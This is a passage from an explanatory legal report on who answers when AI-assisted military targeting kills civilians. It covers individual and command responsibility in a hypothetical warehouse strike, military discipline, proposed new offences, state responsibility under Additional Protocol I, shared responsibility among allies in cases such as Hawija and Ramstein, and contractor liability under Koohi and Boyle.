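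Spadaro gives several reasons to reject this. A commander must be able to punish subordinates or hand them over for prosecution, and can do neither to a weapon. Controlling a tool is also different from having authority over a person. Coco calls Buchan and Tsagourias's view a minority one with no support yet in case law. Buchan and Tsagourias cite the Yugoslavia tribunal's Halilović judgment in favour of treating the failure as the commander's own, but even that judgment said that the commander was responsible "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates".

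### Five people and a warehouse

A hypothetical strike shows how these rules work together. A charity stores flour in a warehouse where 30 of its workers sleep. An army's software detects lorries visiting at night and labels the warehouse an ammunition store. A software engineer built the labelling model a year earlier. An analyst confirms the label, a target officer prepares the file, a commander approves the strike, and a crew fires a missile that kills all 30 workers.

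In the simplest version, everyone is a little careless and nobody suspects the truth. The engineer tested the model on too few warehouses. The analyst took the flour sacks for sandbags. The target officer didn't ask for a newer picture, the commander read only the label, and the crew received only coordinates. None of them is guilty of attacking civilians under the Rome Statute, and none was reckless, because none noticed a serious risk. Because no subordinate committed a crime, the commander isn't liable through command responsibility.

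The results change if one person knows more while the other four remain as before:

| Person | What this person now knew and did | Under the Rome Statute | If recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Knew the model mislabelled one warehouse in three, and hid the test results to meet a deadline | Probably not guilty | Uncertain, because the engineer was far removed from the attack |
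| Analyst | Recognised the charity's lorries, and confirmed the label so that the army would kill the workers | Probably guilty, through innocent colleagues | Probably guilty |
| Target officer | Suspected a food store, but skipped the check to meet a quota | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Commander | Read a report that the building held only civilians, and approved the strike | Guilty | Guilty |
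| Crew | Saw after launch that the people were civilians, and let the missile fly on when they could have diverted it | Disputed | Disputed |

The engineer is the hardest contributor to convict. Spadaro notes that prosecutors would have to connect work done long before the crime, perhaps in peacetime, to an armed conflict and show that the work caused the crime. An engineer who deliberately programmed a weapon to attack civilians would be much easier to convict than one who hid a bad test result.

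The crew's guilt depends on whether failing to stop an attack counts as directing one. As far as they knew, they fired lawfully, but they then did nothing to stop the attack. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), committing a crime by omission fits crimes defined by a result, such as a death. The Rome Statute defines this crime by conduct, directing an attack, whereas an earlier treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires death or serious injury. The crew's failure therefore fits the protocol's definition better. If they had seen the workers before launch and fired anyway, there would be little doubt about their guilt.

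Now suppose that the target officer knew civilians were inside and listed the warehouse anyway, and that the commander had ignored two complaints about the officer doing this before. The commander could be guilty through command responsibility, because a subordinate committed a crime that the commander should have expected. If the complaints had instead been about the officer's carelessness, and the officer had made an honest mistake, the commander would not be guilty, even though the commander was just as negligent and the same 30 people died.

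Knowledge can also be divided so that no one person knows enough to be convicted. The analyst might recognise the charity's lorries in the picture but think the charity has sold them. The target officer might know that the charity still uses those lorries but never see the picture. If they talked for a minute, they would realise what the warehouse was used for. A court considers what each accused person knew, so it can't combine their knowledge to convict either of them.

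### Military discipline

Armed forces can punish people for much less than a war crime. American military law, for example, makes it an offence to neglect one's duties, even without intending harm. Commanders can also reprimand people, remove them from their posts or withdraw their qualifications. Spadaro mentions a proposal by James Kraska, a professor of naval law, for a broader "command accountability" that combines such measures with criminal responsibility.

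An American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people in October 2015. According to Cox, Human Rights Watch told the Pentagon that reckless violations of the law of war are war crimes. The military concluded that its personnel had not known they were attacking a hospital and brought no criminal charges, but it took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people.

In the simplest version of the warehouse strike, an army could discipline the analyst for a rushed check and the target officer for using an old picture. It could remove the commander for running a staff that worked this way. The crew did nothing wrong. If the engineer worked for a contractor in the army's home country, the military usually couldn't discipline them, but the contractor could dismiss them.

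Discipline suits the problem of many hands because each person answers for a specific duty rather than for all 30 deaths. It is also quicker than a trial. But an armed force that disciplines its own members may protect its leaders or its reputation, and often keeps the penalties secret, as the Navy did after the Gettysburg shootdown. The families of the dead may never learn who was punished, and may see a reprimand as a very small response.

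### Named duties, better records and new offences

Several proposals would make individual responsibility easier to establish. *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (Boulanin and Bo, 2023) recommends that states write a "scheme of responsibility" that specifies who must do what, and where one person's duty ends and the next begins. In the warehouse case, it might require the target officer to confirm a building's current use and the engineer to report error rates to the people who would rely on the model. Each could then be held responsible for failing to do so.

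Thompson would also appoint overseers to look for structural faults and recommend changes, so that people know whom to blame if nobody fixes a known fault. Thompson acknowledges the irony that this solution to the problem of many hands "requires creating more hands". The overseers need independence but also inside knowledge, which people with friends in the organisation can get most easily.

Named duties could also produce more crumple zones. An army could give a junior officer the duty to verify 100 targets a day and then blame that officer for the one that was wrong. To prevent this, the scheme would also have to name whoever sets the workload, and let the officer refuse a target without penalty when there isn't time to check it.

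Boulanin and Bo also want armed forces to record decisions so that investigators can trace an attack back to the people who influenced it. A log could show that the commander opened the file for four seconds, or that the analyst reported a doubt which the target officer deleted. Besides exposing carelessness, it would protect people who had been careful. However, the force that keeps the log also controls who can read it, and the log may not explain why a model produced a label. Boulanin and Bo suggest that states might ban algorithms too opaque to investigate, but this could exclude many of the image-recognition programs that armies already use.

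Coco also discusses requiring operators to fully justify each recommendation they accept, but with hundreds of targets a day, they would probably start pasting in the same explanation.

Other proposals would change the criminal law. Law professor Jens David Ohlin has suggested a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider going further, with offences based on negligence or even *strict liability*, which requires no guilty mind. These offences would carry lower sentences to reflect the lesser blame. The threat of punishment might encourage operators to check more carefully, though Coco notes that researchers disagree about whether accountability reduces automation bias.

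A recklessness offence would cover the target officer who suspected the target was a food store, but not the analyst who sincerely mistook flour sacks for sandbags. A negligence offence could cover the analyst too, if a reasonable analyst would have looked again. Strict liability could cover even the crew who received only coordinates. Spadaro warns that punishing people without fault would be unfair and would weaken the moral authority of international criminal law. Commanders might add that soldiers who fear prison for an honest error will hesitate when a real missile is coming. That objection is serious for a Patriot crew but weak for a staff with two weeks to prepare.

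The case for a new offence is strongest for the people who decide to put a system into use. An official who reads that a model mislabels one warehouse in three, and sends it to a targeting staff anyway, has time to think and knows the risk. An offence of *reckless deployment* could cover that official without proof of what anyone involved in the later strike intended. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the official had read the test results, which might encourage officials not to read them. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a named person to review and sign the results before anyone uses the system.

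## When must a state or a company answer for the harm?

In the hypothetical warehouse strike, five careless people kill 30 charity workers, and none of the five is guilty of a war crime. Their state may still owe the families compensation, because a state can break international law even if none of its people committed a crime. The company that supplied the software is much harder to hold liable.

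### Responsibility without a guilty person

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rules on state responsibility in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers' conduct in their official role is attributable to their state, even if they disobey orders. Because the analyst, the target officer and the commander all acted for the same state, nobody has to work out which of them made the decisive mistake.

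A state's responsibility for the software engineer's work is harder to establish if the engineer worked for a private company, because a state answers for a company's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when officials direct the particular work. But the state does answer for the officers who chose the program and relied on it.

Attributing an attack is often the easy part of a case. In a lawsuit over the 2007 Dutch bombing of a walled compound in Chora, Afghanistan, nobody disputed that the Netherlands was responsible for the bombing, according to the judgment reproduced in ICRC's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)*. The parties argued over whether the attack was lawful.

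To hold a state responsible, claimants must identify a rule that it broke and show that the breach caused their loss. Civilian deaths alone don't prove a breach, because soldiers may sometimes lawfully attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, as *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains. Families of aircrew shot down by their own side will seldom find a rule that was broken, because the law on choosing targets protects civilians and enemies who can no longer fight.

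### The duty to verify a target

For mistaken strikes, the most important rule is probably Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target isn't civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is. Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A staff with two weeks must therefore do much more than the quick check required of a crew with 20 seconds.

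The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states do and accept as binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relies on the customary duty to verify targets to argue that the Minab strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", even if nobody meant to hit a school. The Dutch court that decided the Chora case in 2022 also treated Article 57 as custom and applied it to a conflict between a state and an armed group, according to the Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan*.

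Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians when a commander sincerely but carelessly mistakes a school for a barracks and attacks it. Some say it doesn't, because the commander aimed at what he or she believed was a barracks. Others say a mistake is an excuse only if a reasonable commander could have made it. The Chora judges took the second approach, asking whether a commander could reasonably have decided to attack on the information available at the time.

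The duty to verify makes this disagreement less important, because a staff that makes a careless mistake has usually skipped a check it could have done. The state would then be responsible for skipping the check, even if the honest mistake excused the attack itself. It could still argue that the check would have made no difference, but that argument would be weak in the Minab case, where the change was visible from space.

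A test based on what one commander knew also suits a network badly. The commander at Minab may have known nothing about the analyst's 2019 note, so judges who looked only at the commander's information might find the decision reasonable. But Article 57 also covers planners, and the analyst worked for the same state, so judges could ask what the whole staff could feasibly have found out. This broader test seems better, since otherwise a state could reduce its responsibility by keeping its commanders badly informed, but courts have seldom had to choose between the two.

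The state lost the Chora case because it could no longer produce concrete intelligence about the compound. Just Security's *Dutch Court Applying IHL Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims* reports that the judges accepted that the compound might well have been a military target, but said the state had to substantiate this. They also expected the military to keep such information for as long as victims can sue, which was five years. A similar rule would give armed forces a strong reason to log what their targeting software showed and who saw it. Courts in many other countries would leave more of the burden of proof on the victims.

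### Must lawyers review the software?

Article 36 of the same protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party to the protocol but conducts legal reviews of its weapons under its own policy.

It is unclear whether decision-support software needs such a review. On a narrow reading, a program that draws yellow boxes on drone video is not a weapon, just as binoculars are not. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, has defended a wider reading that would include such systems as means or methods of warfare. The wider reading fits the text better, since "means or method" would add little if reviews covered only weapons. But it needs a limit, because a spreadsheet of fuel stocks also influences attacks. States could reasonably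 review only the software that identifies or ranks targets.

Updates raise the same problem. A 2006 Red Cross guide advises states to review a weapon again after modifying it. Suppose the army in the drilling-rig example lowers its labelling program's alert threshold from 0.75 to 0.60. Analysts will start receiving alerts about vehicles that scored too low to trigger them before, but a lawyer who reviews only the bomb will miss the change because the bomb and the aircraft stay the same.

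A full review of every update would be impractical if new models arrive each month. An army could instead decide in advance which changes require one, such as any that increase false "launcher" labels on a fixed set of test pictures. A targeting program that passes review could still be unlawful to rely on in a particular case, such as for an entry made ten years ago for a site beside a row of houses. Wood's anti-tank weapon, similarly, could be lawful in general but not in a field full of farm machinery.

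### When several states share a network

Under Article 16 of the Commission's rules, a state is responsible for helping another state commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the helper committed it. According to the Commission's commentary, the helper must also intend to facilitate the act, though scholars disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. A government that sends coordinates to an ally in good faith is therefore probably not responsible under this article, even if it knows that the ally sometimes makes mistakes.

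In 2020, André Nollkaemper, Jean d'Aspremont and other scholars published the *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*. Under these principles, states share responsibility when each commits a wrongful act and together they contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided between them. The victims could then generally claim full reparation from any one of those states, leaving the states to split the cost.

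Suppose one state plans a strike from an old file and its ally drops the bomb without asking how old the file is. Article 16 would require proof that the planning state knew the circumstances. Under the 2020 principles, each state could answer for its own failure to verify the target. But the principles aren't binding, and they still require each state to have broken a rule, so the victims get nothing if the planners and the attackers each behaved reasonably.

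### Hawija: bombing on an ally's intelligence

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s from the American-led coalition bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up and wrecked the surrounding area. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026) puts the civilian death toll at 70 or more, while lawyers for the survivors say at least 85.

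The United States and its closest intelligence partners chose the targets and passed them to other allies to attack. An official commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager, a former minister, found that the Dutch had no intelligence of their own and could not verify what the Americans told them, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). No military lawyer was there to advise the "red card holder", the Dutch officer who could refuse a strike. The Dutch approved the attack after the Americans investigated and advised that civilian casualties were unlikely at night, according to DutchNews.nl's *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). A minister had told parliament that the pilot could have aborted the mission, but the commission said the pilot had no say.

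The red card was meant to keep the decision with the Dutch, but the officer holding it could only judge a file that someone else had written. According to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, the commission concluded that the Dutch could and should have known that many people, including displaced families, lived in the area.

Survivors are suing the Dutch state in The Hague. The state says the strike followed a careful study of daily life in the area, and that the collateral damage estimate predicted harm only to a building next to the factory. According to PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case*, the state also argued that it couldn't show the court the supporting documents because most were classified and held by the United States. In January 2024 the judges told the state to provide more evidence and assigned other judges to decide what it could withhold.

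The case was still pending in July 2026. That month, the Dutch Ministry of Defence advised its minister in a memo not to pay individual victims, although parliament had voted to ask the government to look into paying them. The ministry maintains that it isn't liable because the attack was lawful. An earlier minister described this position as "responsible but not liable" (DutchNews.nl, 2020). The government has paid about €4 million for community projects, and the defence minister went to Hawija in January 2026 to apologise in person.

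The Dutch treated victims of another strike differently. In March 2016 they bombed a building at the University of Mosul using American intelligence that was seven weeks old, and killed seven civilians. Islamic State members had apparently left by then, and two families were moving out. In March 2026 the ministry apologised and offered the next of kin compensation, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*. US Central Command, which had planned the target, still calls the report of civilian deaths "non-credible", but only the Netherlands has sent investigators to ask about them.

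### Ramstein and Noor Khan: helping without firing

Two Yemeni men whose relatives died in a 2012 strike wanted Germany to act against the use of Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, to relay signals to drones over Yemen. American pilots in the United States control the drones through a fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a satellite station forwards the signal. German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) explains that the curvature of the Earth rules out a direct link.

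The men partly won in 2019, when an appeal court told the government to assure itself that American drone operations in their home region were lawful, according to ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. A higher court overturned that ruling, and on 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed their complaint.

Germany's constitutional court accepted that the country can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty arises only if there is a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The court found no such danger in Yemen because, in its view, the United States took enough account of the need to protect civilians. According to osna.fm's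 *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* (2025), this allowed the court to leave open whether Germany was itself responsible for the drone operations.

The word "systematic" matters most for networks. One bad strike wouldn't meet the condition, however clear the mistake. A partner's habit of attacking from old files without checking them might meet it, but a bereaved family would struggle to prove that habit from outside. Paulina Starski, a law professor in Freiburg, disputed the court's view of the strikes themselves. She told German television that attackers who don't know exactly whom they are attacking must assume the person is a civilian, according to DW's *US drone war* (2025).

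In 2011 an American drone killed more than 40 people in Pakistan, including Noor Khan's father. Khan argued that British officials who gave the CIA information about people's locations might be assisting murder under English law, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Drones challenge barred by act of state doctrine* (2014). In January 2014 England's Court of Appeal refused to decide the claim because a ruling for Khan would "necessarily entail a condemnation of the activities of a foreign sovereign state", in the words of WLR Daily's *Regina (Noor Khan) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2014).

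Each court applied its own country's law, so the cases don't settle what Article 16 means. They do suggest that courts question a state much more closely when its own aircraft drop the bomb. Germany and Britain have not had to defend any strike to which they contributed a signal or a location. As armed forces divide attacks among more allies, more of those allies will contribute to strikes they don't have to defend.

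### Iran Air 655 and the makers of Aegis

Relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655 sued in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States*, they claimed that the Navy had been negligent and that the companies that made the ship's Aegis system had designed it badly. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992.

American law lets people sue the government for negligence, except for "combatant activities" in wartime. The judges held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as war although Congress hadn't declared one, and that the exception applied even when the Navy hit the wrong target. They dismissed the claims against the companies on the same grounds, reasoning that if Congress didn't want the Navy to owe a duty of care to people it fires on, victims shouldn't be able to impose one by suing the manufacturer. The court therefore never considered whether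 leaving altitude off the main display was a design fault.

The Iranian state had more success. It sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States did not admit legal liability but agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim.

The families of Minab may find it hard to repeat the outcome of the airliner case. Iran took that case to the court under civil aviation treaties, which don't cover a missile hitting a school, and the United States has since left a friendship treaty that Iran used in other disputes. Iranian courts can rule against the United States, but international law generally gives a state immunity in foreign courts for what its forces do in war.

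### What protects contractors now

The reasoning in *Koohi* still protects companies. In 2009 an appeals court in Washington extended it to contractors working alongside the military, and under its command, in combat operations. Courts have disagreed about how far the protection goes when a contractor ignores the military's instructions.

The Supreme Court created a second defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch. A manufacturer isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government about any dangers it knew of and the government didn't. The state secrets privilege can end a case before a court reaches either defence, as in the lawsuit against Raytheon over the F/A-18 shot down in 2003.

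The *Boyle* defence is harder to apply to a program that learned from examples than to a hatch, because an officer can approve a hatch's dimensions but nobody specifies in advance which farm vehicles a model will misidentify as launchers. A company that hid test results, as the engineer did in one version of the warehouse strike, would also fail the defence's condition about warnings. It might still escape liability under *Koohi*, which doesn't depend on how the company behaved before the fighting.

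The military is therefore better placed than the victims to hold a supplier to account. It could write a maximum error rate into the contract and require the company to report faults. The contract should also specify who checks the data, since Palantir said after Minab that it wasn't responsible for the data in its system.

### War torts

In 2016, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed the more radical remedy of making states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, even if no one had a guilty mind. Most legal systems have a law of torts, or civil wrongs, alongside criminal law, so a driver who carelessly kills a pedestrian may owe the family damages without being a murderer. The law of war has very little comparable for individual victims. Crootof's 2022 article *War Torts* extended the proposal to civilian harm in armed conflict generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

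Under the broader version, the survivors of Hawija could be paid without proving that the strike was unlawful or seeing American documents. Victims also wouldn't have to find out which part of a network failed. They would still need to know whose network it was, and people in Hawija didn't know for four years that the Dutch had bombed them.

Crootof also expects liability to make states more careful. The 1996 rates give a sense of scale. For the 123 young children and 34 other victims whom Airwars identified at Minab, and assuming that the 34 were all wage earners, compensation would come to:

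123 × $150,000 + 34 × $300,000 = $28.65 million

Spending an extra hour on each of 1,000 targets, at $100 an hour, would cost $100,000. A staff that had to pay for its mistakes from its own budget would find the extra checks cheaper than the mistakes. But if those payments came from a defence budget of around $1 trillion, they would take up about 0.003 percent of it, and commanders might hardly notice. Some would object that putting a fixed price on civilian deaths makes them look like an ordinary expense.

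The Dutch ministry's memo on Hawija shows the practical objections a government is likely to raise to compensation. According to the memo, paying for one lawful strike would create an expectation of payment after every future one. Ten years later, officials can hardly establish who lost what or exclude people who sympathised with Islamic State, and paying only the well-documented victims would be unfair to the rest.

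The ministry caused some of these difficulties itself. It kept its role secret for years, and the memo admits that the ministry knew of a compensation office in Kirkuk but took no steps towards individual payments. The objection about lawful strikes is stronger. A state that must pay no matter how careful it was might stay out of a coalition that protects civilians, and an enemy might put more people near its weapons to make attacking them more expensive. Liability could give governments another reason to hide their strikes.

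The largest obstacle is that the states that carry out most airstrikes would have to agree to pay for the harm. Crootof's narrower 2016 proposal would cost them less, but it wouldn't have helped at Minab or Hawija because people approved the targets there.
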